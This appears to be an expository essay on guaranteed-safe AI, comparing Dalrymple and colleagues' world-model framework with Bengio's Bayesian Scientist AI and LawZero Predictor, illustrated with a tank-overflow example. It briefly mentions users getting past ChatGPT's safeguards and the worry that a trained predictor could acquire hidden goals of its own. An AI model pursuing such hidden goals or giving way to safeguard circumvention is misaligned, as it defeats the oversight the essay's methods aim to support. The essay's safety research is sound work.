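# Learned Bayesian predictors as the world model in guaranteed-safe AI

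## Background: guaranteed-safe AI and learned Bayesian predictors

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches that aim to give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a proof that the system meets a stated requirement or an upper bound on the probability that it does not. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named and defined the family. Such a guarantee holds only relative to a world model, a description of how the system's outputs would affect the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues want this description to be mathematical and open to audit. One of them, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has since 2023 pursued a programme centred instead on a neural network that would be trained to approximate Bayesian reasoning over a great many explanations of the data. He would use the network's probabilities to decide which actions are too dangerous to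 allow.

### The three components

Developers mostly judge AI systems by testing them. Dalrymple and colleagues object that testing finds some failures but doesn't quantify the rest. ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Even a long record without failures is evidence only about conditions like those tested. For example, a car that has driven a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles, but that conclusion no longer follows if human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around it.

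A safety guarantee that covers untested cases needs a description of those cases, which the world model provides. Guaranteed-safe AI also uses a safety specification, which states in the terms of the world model which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier, a procedure that proves or bounds how far the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For a self-driving car, the world model would describe the vehicle, the road, the weather and the behaviour of other road users. The specification could be a ranked set of traffic rules, and the verifier would have to show that the driving software follows those rules in the situations the model describes. Without a world model, one could still check the software's commands, for example that it never orders full throttle and full brake together. But checking commands alone cannot rule out a collision, because collisions also depend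 on the car's surroundings.

The verifier can be large and untrustworthy, even another AI system, as long as it produces a certificate, such as a proof, that a small trusted program can check. A proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. People then have to trust the checker, the specification and the world model, but not the verifier.

Under Definition 3.1 of the paper, a guaranteed-safe system has a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together. The definition sets a condition on each. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier's guarantee may be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that converges on the right answer as computation grows. The world model should cover every potential future effect that bears on the specification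 and, where feasible, overapproximate, which means allowing for more than will really happen. The definition allows a single world model, a set of them, or a distribution over them, and the same options for specifications.

An appendix writes the world model as a function:

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$$

Here $S$ is the set of states the world can be in, $A$ the set of actions and $O$ the set of observations. $\Delta(O \times S)$ is the set of all probability distributions over the next observation and the next state, and $\mathcal{P}$ denotes the set of its subsets. For a given state and action, the model returns a set of distributions. If the set has only one member, the probabilities are definite; otherwise, the true distribution could be any of the members. The definition can therefore represent Knightian uncertainty, the kind to which nobody can attach a probability.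 The specification maps a policy (the rule by which the system picks its actions) and a world model to a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result falls in a permitted range.

Bengio's network fits the literal wording of this definition, since a Bayesian posterior is a distribution over world models. But in the surrounding text, Dalrymple and colleagues write that the world model, or its relevant aspects, should be auditable or monitorable at run time, and they place a trained black-box simulator near the bottom of their scale of world models.

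### Theories, priors and posteriors

A theory, in the Bayesian sense used here, is one complete hypothesis about how the data arise, which assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. Before looking at the data, a Bayesian reasoner gives each theory $T$ a prior probability $P(T)$. The data $D$ then reweight the theories according to how probable each one made them, a quantity that statisticians call the likelihood, $P(D \mid T)$. The result is the posterior:

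$$P(T \mid D) = \frac{P(T)\,P(D \mid T)}{\sum_{T'} P(T')\,P(D \mid T')}$$

The denominator only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one, but the prior has to be chosen. In his 2024 post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests a prior proportional to $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the theory's length in bits in some chosen language. If two theories fit the data equally well and one takes ten more bits to write down, the longer one ends up 1,024 times less probable. This is a numerical form of Occam's razor, and it makes the choice of language important. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues treat that choice as an open question in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the design in full.

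To predict anything, the reasoner averages over the theories. The posterior predictive is the probability of an event $Y$, given a question or situation $X$, with each theory's answer weighted by its posterior:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, T)$$

### Amortized inference

Both sums run over all theories, so they cannot be computed in practice for any rich space of theories. Bengio and colleagues use wet grass to illustrate the problem. It is easy to say how probable wet grass is if it rains, but finding how probable rain is given wet grass requires adding up all the other ways the grass could have become wet, such as snow, sleet or a sprinkler, and all their combinations. A standard workaround, Markov chain Monte Carlo, takes a long random walk through the theories, designed to visit each in proportion to its posterior probability in the long run. The walk can be very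 slow, and it can stay around one cluster of good theories without ever reaching another.

Amortized inference trains a network once, which takes considerable computation, and the network then quickly returns approximate posteriors for new data sets. *From Mice to Trains* (2026), which applies the method to graph data, describes the computation needed for each reuse as negligible. *Posterior SBC* (2025), which covers how to check such networks, reports that inference typically takes well under a second.

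The training does not require anyone to know the correct posteriors in advance. A simulator is enough. The programmer draws a theory $z$ from the prior, lets the simulator generate data $y$ from that theory, and repeats this $N$ times. The network $q_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, takes in each $y$ and outputs a probability distribution over theories. Training then looks for the parameters with the smallest average penalty, which *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) writes as

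$$\hat{\phi} = \arg\min_{\phi} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} S\big(q_{\phi}(\cdot \mid y^{(n)}),\, z^{(n)}\big)$$

$S$ is a scoring rule, for instance minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the theory that produced the data. Among all the simulated runs that yield a particular data set $y$, the fraction that came from each theory equals, in the long run, that theory's posterior probability given $y$. The network receives only $y$, so it gets the lowest possible average penalty by outputting these posterior probabilities.

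That argument assumes perfect optimization, unlimited simulation and a network flexible enough to represent the posterior. A real network falls short of this ideal, and its answers do not show by how much, so *Posterior SBC* calls for strong diagnostics before anyone trusts the network.

*Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) classifies amortized methods by the Bayesian quantity that the network approximates. The difference matters for a world model because users can sample and inspect theories from a network that approximates the posterior over theories, whereas a network that approximates the posterior predictive directly returns only a probability. The term "learned Bayesian predictor" covers both kinds of network.

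### Bengio's proposal

Bengio made the proposal in May 2023. *AI Scientists* describes two networks. The first, called the "AI Scientist", would generate theories in proportion to their posterior probability. It would represent the theories implicitly, so users could sample them one at a time without the network listing them all. The second, trained only by the AI Scientist, would answer questions by returning the posterior predictive. People would choose a tiny threshold for the probability of major harm, and any action predicted to exceed it would not go ahead.

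Bengio argues that ordinary training, though it produces networks that predict well, tends to settle on one explanation. Maximum likelihood, the usual method, rewards a network for fitting the data, so a network that relies on a single well-fitting theory scores as well as one that considers all such theories. More data of the same kind may not help, because different causal theories can predict the same passive observations. Suppose a plant's records show that a valve runs hot whenever it sticks. The heat could be the cause of the sticking or the result of it. Both explanations fit the records equally well, however long the records are, but a cooling fan would prevent the fault only if heat is the cause. A network that had adopted just one explanation would confidently predict whether the fan would work, and might be wrong.

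Bayesian averaging prevents confident mistakes only if the network keeps the rival theories. Bengio acknowledges this in the 2024 post, where he says that omitting a plausible theory is the most serious error his network could make. He also assumes that the training data are genuine and that the correct theory has a description of reasonable length. He goes further than averaging and proposes rejecting an action if any plausible theory predicts that it would cause major harm. He would prefer a mathematical proof that no such theory exists, an approach he credits to Dalrymple.

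The 2025 paper turned the sketch into a design called Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that explains data and answers questions with calibrated probabilities. It keeps the division of labour from 2023 but renames the parts. A "world model" generates theories, and an "inference machine" answers questions. (Dalrymple and colleagues use "world model" more broadly, for whatever plays that role in a guarantee.) Bengio and colleagues divide the work this way because they expect that describing how the world works takes far less information than answering questions about it, just as the rules of Go fit on a page but strong play takes a large network. Real data would then have to identify only the leading theories, and simulations from those theories could train the inference machine for as long as the computing budget lasts. As computation grows without limit, the answers converge on the true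 posterior predictive. According to the paper, researchers had so far tried these methods only on domain-specific theories short enough for networks far smaller than frontier models to generate.

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero's main theoretical paper to date, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes a Predictor that approximates a posterior over true-or-false statements in natural language. Under stated assumptions, the paper proves a bound on the probability that training yields a Predictor that is dangerous because of goals of its own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains the central condition, which is that training never rewards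 the system for the real-world consequences of its answers. However, the theorem measures danger relative to the posterior, and the paper leaves open whether a posterior formed from finite data captures the relevant hazards, so a Predictor with no agenda could still underestimate the probability of an accident.

### A tank that may overflow

For example, suppose a controller fills a tank 24 times a day and can fill it fast or slow. Suppose its records rule out all but three theories: the valve works normally, the valve sticks, or the level sensor drifts.

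| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of overflow, fast fill | Chance of overflow, slow fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal valve | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Valve that sticks | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Sensor that drifts | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.002 |

Fills are independent of one another given the theory, but not when the theory is unknown, because an overflow in the morning is then evidence of a faulty sensor and makes another in the afternoon more likely.

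In the terms of Definition 3.1, the table is a distribution over three world models. The specification might cap the probability of an overflow during a day, and the verifier would have to show that the controller's choice of fills respects the cap. The posterior predictive for one fast fill is

$$0.90 \times 0.001 + 0.09 \times 0.02 + 0.01 \times 0.30 = 0.0009 + 0.0018 + 0.0030 = 0.0057$$

An engineer who kept only the best-supported theory would have estimated the risk at 0.001, too low by a factor of nearly six. More than half of the 0.0057 risk comes from the drifting-sensor theory, which has a weight of 0.01.

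A technician can read the table, recalibrate the sensor and strike out the last row, and a proof program can take the entries as premises. A well-trained network in the table's place would also return the correct number for a fast fill, 0.0057, but it would have no rows to read, edit or use as premises. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) holds that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish that a world model is safe, since errors can also enter through memory, planning or feedback. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) asks for learned models that are formally analyzable as well as predictive, and cites early results as signs that the combination is feasible. Can a network that returns correct numbers replace a model that people and proof programs can inspect?

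## Three meanings of an "explicit" world model

People use "explicit" for three different properties of a world model, and whether a learned predictor can replace an inspectable model depends on which one they mean. A world model is separate if someone can query it independently of the policy that chooses actions. It is readable if people can inspect its variables and the mechanisms that connect them. It is formal if it has mathematical semantics that a program can use in proofs.

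A model can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose the tank's controller had learned by trial and error to fill slowly when an overflow was likely. It would contain no separate model, because nobody could get the probability of an overflow from it. A network that returns an overflow probability of 0.0057 for a fast fill is separate, but neither readable nor formal. An engineer's note that fast fills "often" cause an overflow when the sensor drifts is readable, but no proof program can calculate with "often". A matrix of transition probabilities between a million unnamed states is formal, but an engineer could not tell from it whether it accounts for a faulty sensor.

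### Which sense each proposal relies on

Dalrymple and colleagues use the word "explicit" when answering the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that every strategy for safe AI depends on assumptions about the world, and that "a world model simply makes these assumptions explicit". The model must therefore be readable, so that people can find and dispute its assumptions. It must be formal, since they describe it as a "mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world". It must also be separate from the AI system, because they want the guarantee to hold even if that system remains uninterpretable. They are least firm about readability. The model "ideally should be interpretable and understandable", but they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. To model people, they would rather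 list a set of possible behaviours and have the verifier check every one.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, set a stricter standard in the guaranteed-safe AI programme it began in 2024. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), requires the modelling language to be "both human-understandable and amenable to formal methods". Dalrymple's reason is that every certificate depends on the world model, so teams of people have to audit it before anyone treats it as true. Where exact reasoning about the model takes too much computation, he would let a neural network approximate that reasoning by amortized inference. The network would calculate answers from a model that people had already read, rather than replace it.

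By May 2026 ARIA had moved its machine-learning budget into tools for formal verification. In a second thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann still requires formal semantics but now expects AI agents, more than people, to use the modelling language. People would focus their auditing on "the specs and surrounding assumptions", where the trust base concentrates. A world model is largely a collection of assumptions, so people still need to be able to read it.

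Both theses point out that a neural network is a continuous function, which a formal language can express. A prover could therefore show, in principle, that a network's output for a fast fill never exceeds 0.01. But this would be a theorem about the network's arithmetic, and it would apply to the tank only if there were grounds for thinking that the arithmetic matches the tank's behavior. Dalrymple asks for semantics that define "a state space and a dynamics", that is, the situations that can arise and how one leads to another. The safety specification also has to refer to those situations, because a prover can bound the probability of an overflow only if some set of states in the model represents an overflow.

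Bengio's proposals rely mainly on separateness. The cautious rule in his 2024 post works with theories that return probabilities of harm, whether or not anyone can read them. Only the mathematical proof he would prefer needs formal theories. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues kept both the world model and the inference machine separate from any agent whose actions these components check. Their design adds some readability, because the system summarizes its reasons and a person or another AI can question each argument, much as scientists review each other's work. But they use the word "explicit" in another sense, writing that both components have "an explicit notion of uncertainty", which roughly means that the components attach probabilities to their outputs.

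### What the network leaves implicit

Everything in the tank's table is explicit. The column of weights is the distribution over theories, each row is a theory, and the valve, sensor and overflow are named variables. A learned model can leave any of these three implicit in its parameters, and the consequences depend on which.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe the method in Bengio's 2024 post as training networks to "implicitly estimate and sample from the posterior distribution" over theories. Only the distribution is implicit. Each theory the network outputs can be a causal model with named variables, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring theories that can be translated into natural language and back with little error.

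However, reading theories one at a time is a slow way to learn the distribution. An ideal sampler for the tank would produce the drifting-sensor theory once in 100 draws on average, even though that theory accounts for more than half of the risk of a fast fill. An engineer who read 100 draws would have a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of never seeing it, and would have to read 459 draws to bring that chance below 1%.

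A network that approximates the posterior predictive directly leaves the theories implicit too. A video simulator, which predicts the next frames from the previous ones and an action, leaves even the variables implicit. People can watch its simulated tank overflow, but no number inside it is labeled "water level".

### How the 2026 predictor represents the world

The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues described in 2026 has named variables. Each is Boolean (true or false), and its name is a statement in natural language, mathematics or code, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". The statement must describe a definite property of the world, so "Hello!" does not qualify, but a statement that Yoshua said "Hello!" does. Given a statement $y$ and a context $x$ of other statements, the Predictor returns a single number, $Q(y \mid x)$, its estimate of the posterior probability of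 $y$ given $x$. For instance, $y$ could be that the tank overflows at noon, and $x$ that the controller fills it fast. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries.

Before training, a step the paper calls epistemic contextualization sorts the data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements become factual observations. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. If an operator writes "the sensor is fine" in the shift log, the training data contain the fact that the operator wrote it. Whether the sensor is fine is a separate, unknown variable with its own probability, so a user can ask either what the operator would write or what is true. Bengio and colleagues worry that a system trained to imitate text also acquires the drives of the people who wrote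 it, and they would start the Predictor from an existing language model only as an experiment.

The split is hard to make. When the level sensor reads 1.8 metres, the record could state that the water stood at 1.8 metres or that the sensor reported 1.8 metres. If the sensor had drifted, a record about the water would be false, violating the mathematical assumption that every record is true. Such records would make a faulty sensor look accurate and so hide the largest source of risk. Bengio and colleagues accept that contextualization may introduce rare errors and advise caution and data checks. They specify what the step must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

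Outside science and mathematics, the data mostly contain claims, without recording the facts behind them. To learn about those facts, the Predictor works with an Explainer, a trained model that proposes statements that might explain the subject of a query. If the query involves someone's claim, the Explainer must include the statement that the claim is true. The Predictor then assigns probabilities to the proposed statements, so training also shapes its estimates of unrecorded facts. The Explainer can also propose a structure for the statements, such as a chain or a dependence diagram, which lets the Predictor evaluate them one at a time.

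At run time, the system can answer directly or go through the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues compare the direct answer to fast intuition and the longer route to slow, deliberate reasoning. On the longer route, the system draws truth values $z$ for the proposed statements $K$ times and averages the results:

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} Q\big(y \mid x, z^{(k)}\big)$$

Suppose the Explainer proposes "the level sensor drifts" for a fast fill. A perfect Predictor would give that statement a probability of 0.01. It would put the chance of an overflow at 0.30 if the statement is true and at about 0.0027 if it is false. Over many draws, the average comes to

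$$0.01 \times 0.30 + 0.99 \times 0.0027 \approx 0.0057$$

The system can return the statement about the sensor along with the number. Statements returned in this way make up an explanation trace.

### From whole theories to single statements

In Bengio's 2024 post, the posterior ranged over whole theories, whereas the 2026 Predictor estimates a posterior over the truth of statements. The network's task has changed more than the mathematics. The probability space that Bengio and colleagues define still includes whole causal models, each with a prior and a posterior probability. Each model is a program that takes a variable and returns the equation that determines that variable's value from other variables and chance. But these models are part of the training target, and a user who queries the Predictor gets the probability of a statement without having to see a causal model.

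That matters because a whole theory can be used to answer many questions. From the drifting-sensor row, anyone can work out that 24 fast fills in a day would almost certainly cause an overflow, since the row gives each fast fill a 0.30 probability of overflow and the fills are independent given the theory. The statement "the level sensor drifts" is not enough on its own to work this out. Someone has to put each further question to the Predictor, and the answers may be inconsistent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the Predictor "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution". Training pushes its answers towards the posterior, which is consistent, but finite training leaves errors.

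For example, the Predictor might directly estimate the probability of an overflow at 0.002, but give 0.01 for a drifting sensor and 0.30 for an overflow if the sensor drifts. The probability of both would then be 0.003, which is more than the 0.002 it gave for an overflow of any kind. An engineer could tolerate a discrepancy that small, but contradictory premises would allow a prover to prove anything, including that the tank is safe.

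Ammann suggests that in fields with uncertain causal structure, such as climate or ecological modelling, verification may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness. The Predictor's raw answers would not meet even that standard, so they would need further processing before a prover could use them, such as widening each answer into an interval until at least one consistent distribution fits all the intervals.

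### Whether a trace shows how the system reached its answer

A language model can write down reasons that had no part in producing its answer. An explanation trace is better evidence of how the answer was produced if the system took the longer route, calculating the final number from the probabilities of the statements in the trace. Bengio and colleagues argue that training would eliminate plausible but irrelevant explanations, because the objective penalizes explanations whose statements have probabilities that don't support the conclusion. They leave experiments to future work.

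Users could test for themselves whether the statement about the sensor affects the probability of an overflow by switching it from false to true. In the example, this should raise the probability from 0.0027 to 0.30.

Even a trace that passes this test can leave out the main cause. Suppose the Explainer proposes "the valve sticks" instead. A perfect Predictor would give that statement a probability of 0.09, and an overflow a probability of 0.02 if the valve sticks and about 0.0043 if it does not:

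$$0.09 \times 0.02 + 0.91 \times 0.0043 \approx 0.0057$$

Every number in the trace is correct, and switching the statement changes the answer almost fivefold, but the sensor does not appear in the trace. Its effect is included in the 0.0043, which the network produced in a single pass. The trace shows how the system combined its estimates but not where each estimate came from. A reader can ask for an explanation of the 0.0043, but the result will be another trace that ends in unexplained numbers.

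The words may also be misleading, because inside the network "the level sensor drifts" could correspond to something that merely accompanies drift, such as the sensor's age. Bengio and colleagues expect training to discourage this, because a statement's ordinary meaning helps to explain more of the paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions than a deviant meaning would, and takes less information to describe. They treat this as an assumption and propose checking it, for instance by comparing the Predictor's answers to paraphrases of one question, or to pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a claim or about the fact itself.

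They also concede that the network may contain information it cannot express in statements, but maintain that their safety theorem does not require fully solving this problem. An auditor who relies on traces is in a weaker position. The auditor can dispute specific statements in a trace, but a trace with nothing alarming in it is poor evidence that the model has no other route to harm.

### Five kinds of model compared

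In the table below, a sampler of causal graphs is a network that outputs diagrams of which variables affect which, ideally in proportion to their posterior probability. A probabilistic program is code that defines a probability distribution by making random choices, and users can condition it on data. The tank's table would take about ten lines of such code. The scores for programs apply only to code that people can follow, which would exclude a million lines with meaningless variable names.

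| Kind of model | Separate | Readable | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Only if another system chooses the actions | Partly: people can read its answers but not its variables | No |
| Video simulator | Yes | Partly: people can watch its frames but cannot find its variables | No: no defined set of states stands for an overflow |
| 2026 predictor | Yes | Partly: statements and traces, without the origin of each probability | No: the target posterior has formal semantics, but the network's answers can contradict one another |
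| Sampler of causal graphs | Yes | Mostly: each graph, with the distribution visible only through samples | Partly: each graph, once it has equations or probabilities attached |
| Probabilistic program | Yes | Yes, at a manageable length | Yes, in a language with defined semantics |

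## How the 2024 position paper ranks world models

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a six-level scale by how much assurance each would give if someone managed to build it. Readable and formal models are harder to build than black-box simulators, but they can support stronger guarantees. In the table below, a probabilistic causal model is a set of variables and a description of how each depends on the others and on chance.

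| Level | World model | Evidence that the model describes the world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the code | None, since there is no model to check |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Comparison of its predictions with real outcomes |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models | A test of whether it gives enough credence to known human-made models |
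| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly built with the help of machine learning | A full audit by experts in the field |
| 4 | Models of real-world phenomena | A formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | No particular model: the specification must hold in every possible world | None needed, since the proof concerns the system alone |

A tank controller that learned by trial and error would be at Level 0 and would fail Definition 3.1, which requires a world model. A Level 1 simulator fits the wording of the definition, but people cannot audit its contents, so it is a borderline case at best. From Level 2 upwards, people have some way of checking what the model contains. Level 5 can still satisfy the definition because the world model is allowed to be a set, and that set can include every possible world.

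A learned posterior over theories, as in Bengio's 2024 post, belongs at Level 2, or at Level 4 with additional checks. A network that returns only the posterior predictive belongs at Level 1 with the simulators, even if its training was fully Bayesian. The 2026 Predictor is harder to place because it gives probabilities for readable statements but not complete causal models.

### Learned simulators at Level 1

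Roboticists already use learned simulators to look for unsafe behaviour. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, by Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), adapts the Veo 2 video model to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras will show after a given series of movements. The policy under test chooses its next movements from the generated images, and the model then generates new ones. This loop continues for eight seconds. People then watch the video and mark it as a success or a failure.

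The team compared these results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots, covering five tasks and eight versions of the policy. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, although it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. The team also tried new backgrounds, distracting toys and unfamiliar objects. For the best policy, predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.86 across these changes, but that figure is based on only a handful of conditions.

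The team edited hazards into the scenes to look for unsafe behavior. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed it without first moving a pair of scissors out of the way. The real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways when the team rebuilt the scenes with props.

Real trials confirmed these findings, so accepting them doesn't require trusting the simulator. A guarantee requires the opposite inference, from few accidents in simulation to few in reality, and any error in the simulator can undermine it. In one generated video, for example, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

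A correct ranking is also not enough to keep risk within a limit. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) lists the risk profile among the things a simulator should preserve, but its central measure is agreement in ranking. Suppose a simulator of the tank underestimated every overflow probability by a factor of ten. It would still rank a slow fill as safer than a fast one, but it would put the risk of a fast fill at 0.00057 instead of 0.0057, and an operator with a limit of 0.001 would wrongly allow the fast fill.

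Newer tests have found errors in how simulators represent failure. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven learned simulators, partly against conventional physics simulators, to find small changes to a scene, such as moving a basket, that sharply reduced a policy's success rate. In a set of two-armed tasks, 95.2% of the learned simulators' responses understated the change in success rate. Even the simulator that best tracked overall success rates was poor at showing at what stage different policies failed. In the tank, a comparable error would be missing the water level above which a fast fill becomes dangerous.

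Engineers cannot assume that such errors make a policy look less successful than it is. The Veo simulator predicted too few successes, but the baseline simulators in *DreamTrue* (2026) tended to show failed grasps as successful. According to the line fitted to their predictions, a policy that never succeeded would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. A further round of training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points, which is still large for a safety estimate.

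A world model may also detect danger without being able to identify the safer action. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) used a world model to screen several possible actions for a simulated robot and select one predicted to be safe. When the world model was an exact copy of the simulator, the share of safe runs rose by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points. Learned models scored up to 0.864 at distinguishing dangerous states from safe ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.551 to 0.560 at comparing actions available in the same state. A tank model with this weakness would detect that a tank was dangerously full but would be little better than chance at predicting whether a fast or a slow fill was riskier.

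Bolla also added errors to the exact simulator. On one set of tasks, a median position error of 3.18 millimetres removed 70% of the safety gain. The loss was smaller on another set, where the confidence intervals overlapped. These results make high detection scores elsewhere less reassuring, such as the 0.91 to 0.97 that the collision detector in *SafeDojo* (2026) scored on the same measure. Those scores do not show how well the detector would compare the actions available to a robot at one moment.

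### The credence test at Level 2

At Level 2, experts can check that the learned generator gives enough credence to a causal model they already know, for instance from the scientific literature. If the network had left out the drifting-sensor theory, the weights of the other two theories would increase to make up the difference, and the predicted risk of a fast fill would fall from 0.0057 to 0.0027. An engineer who knew that sensors drift could discover the omission by checking that theory's weight.

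How much credence is enough? The right amount is the theory's true posterior probability, which requires a sum over all theories. But for two known theories the sum cancels:

$$\frac{P(T_1 \mid D)}{P(T_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(T_1)\,P(D \mid T_1)}{P(T_2)\,P(D \mid T_2)}$$

An expert who can calculate the probability each theory assigns to the data can work out this ratio and compare it with the network's. In the tank example, a sticking valve should be nine times as probable as a drifting sensor. A network that made it 900 times as probable would fail the test, even though it gave both theories some probability.

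Deciding what counts as one theory is harder. A sensor that drifts by three millimetres a day and one that drifts by four belong to different complete theories, and a posterior spread over thousands of these may give each one almost no probability. In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one commenter compares complete theories to floor plans. The chance that a random building has any particular floor plan may be less than one in a million, but it almost certainly has a door. The test therefore has to apply to a class of theories, such as all those in which the sensor drifts, and someone has to decide which of the network's theories belong to that class. A user could also apply a version of the test to the 2026 Predictor by querying the probability of the statement "the level sensor drifts".

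The test can't reveal a theory that nobody has thought of. Suppose the tank's drain can clog, and that a correct posterior would give this theory a weight of 0.01 and a 0.30 chance of overflow on a fast fill. The other three theories would share the remaining 0.99, so the correct risk would be

$$0.99 \times 0.0057 + 0.01 \times 0.30 \approx 0.0086$$

A network that left out the clogged drain would return 0.0057, about a third too low. It would still pass the test, because it would weight all three known theories in the right ratio, 90 to 9 to 1.

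Published theories may also be too easy a test for a network trained on scientific text, because the network could repeat a theory it has read without being able to infer it from data. In a harder test, researchers would keep some known theories out of the training data and check whether the network arrives at them anyway. Success would be some evidence that the network can also find theories nobody has proposed, provided those theories resemble the ones held back.

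### What an audit adds at Level 3

At Level 3, experts read the whole model. They may notice that a theory is missing, whereas a credence test only covers theories someone thought to ask about. For example, an engineer may ask why the drain doesn't appear in any of the tank's three rows. The engineer can also check the 0.30 in the last row against experiments with a faulty sensor, and ask whether the table still applies if the operators start filling the tank with foam.

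In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, says auditors should ask whether a model agrees with the best available science and properly accounts for what scientists don't know. A University of York article says safety-critical systems also need operational boundaries and assurance evidence, in addition to good prediction.

To audit a posterior that is implicit in a network, someone would first have to extract a finite list of theories, and the theories left off the list could matter. If the audited theories have a total weight of $w$, and theory $T$ gives harm a probability $h_T$, the posterior predictive probability of harm is at most

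$$\sum_{T\ \text{audited}} P(T \mid D)\,h_T + (1 - w)$$

because in the worst case every unread theory predicts certain harm. Suppose the experts had audited only the normal-valve and sticking-valve theories, which together have a weight of 0.99. The bound for a fast fill would be $0.0027 + 0.01 = 0.0127$, more than twice the actual figure. To support a limit of 0.001 in this way, they would have to audit more than 99.9% of the posterior by weight. They would also need grounds for trusting the weights, which still come from the network.

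### Proofs at Levels 4 and 5

Level 4 requires a sound abstraction, which allows everything that the physical laws allow and perhaps more. Suppose the tank has a base of one square metre and its inlet pipe can carry at most ten litres a second. By conservation of mass, the water can then rise by at most one centimetre a second, whether or not the valve sticks. A learned posterior would reach Level 4 only if someone proved limits like this for the theories it produces, because training the network does not prove them. The limit also does not solve the sensor problem, because if the sensor has drifted, nobody knows how high the water was at the start.

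At Level 5, the proof concerns only the system. For example, a prover could show from the controller's code that the controller never orders two fast fills within an hour. The proof would hold in any world, with any valve and any sensor. But it would not rule out an overflow, which also depends on the tank. Level 5 therefore gives very strong assurance about a narrow range of specifications.

### The scale for verifiers

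Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a separate scale, from Level 0 to Level 10. The world-model scale rates the grounds for believing the model, and the verifier scale rates how firmly the safety claim follows from it. A high score on one cannot make up for a low score on the other, because even a flawless proof about a Level 1 simulator applies only to the simulator.

Given unlimited training and network capacity, amortized inference converges on the correct answer. This asymptotic guarantee is at Level 6. According to the paper, strong guarantees need a verifier at Levels 8 to 10, but asymptotic guarantees also qualify under Definition 3.1, so a system can count as guaranteed-safe without a strong guarantee.

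The gap matters because every real computation stops after a finite number of steps, and convergence in the limit is consistent with any answer at that point. Suppose a random walk over the tank's theories starts at the normal valve and has one chance in a million of leaving it at each step. With suitable chances of returning, the walk will eventually visit every theory in the right proportion, so it satisfies the asymptotic guarantee. But after 10,000 steps, there is a 99% chance that it has never left the normal valve, in which case the estimated risk of a fast fill will be 0.001 instead of 0.0057.

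A guarantee becomes usable once it gives the rate at which the error shrinks. For example, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of an average of independent draws. If theories were drawn from the exact posterior and their probabilities of harm averaged, about 1.8 million draws would be enough to estimate the risk to within 0.001 with 95% confidence. But a trained network samples from an approximation of the posterior, so the inequality would show only that the average is close to the network's own answer. It would not show how far that answer is from the true one.

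The definition and the scale no longer conflict if the definition is read as the entry requirement for the family and the levels as grades within it. Even then, an operator who has to decide on a fill tonight needs to know how wrong the present estimate could be. A learned posterior with only an asymptotic guarantee does not provide that, so it needs either a bound on its error or a separate verifier whose result doesn't depend on the network being accurate.

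### Is the world too complex to model?

Critics doubt that anyone can build the models at the higher levels. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the initial state of the world, which would be very hard to get. The drifting sensor is a small example, since the water level is uncertain even though conservation of mass is not in doubt. Hatfield-Dodds is milder in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim.

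Dalrymple and colleagues' general reply is that a world model only spells out assumptions that every approach to safety relies on. This is a good argument for stating the assumptions, but it doesn't show that anyone can write down enough of them to prove something useful.

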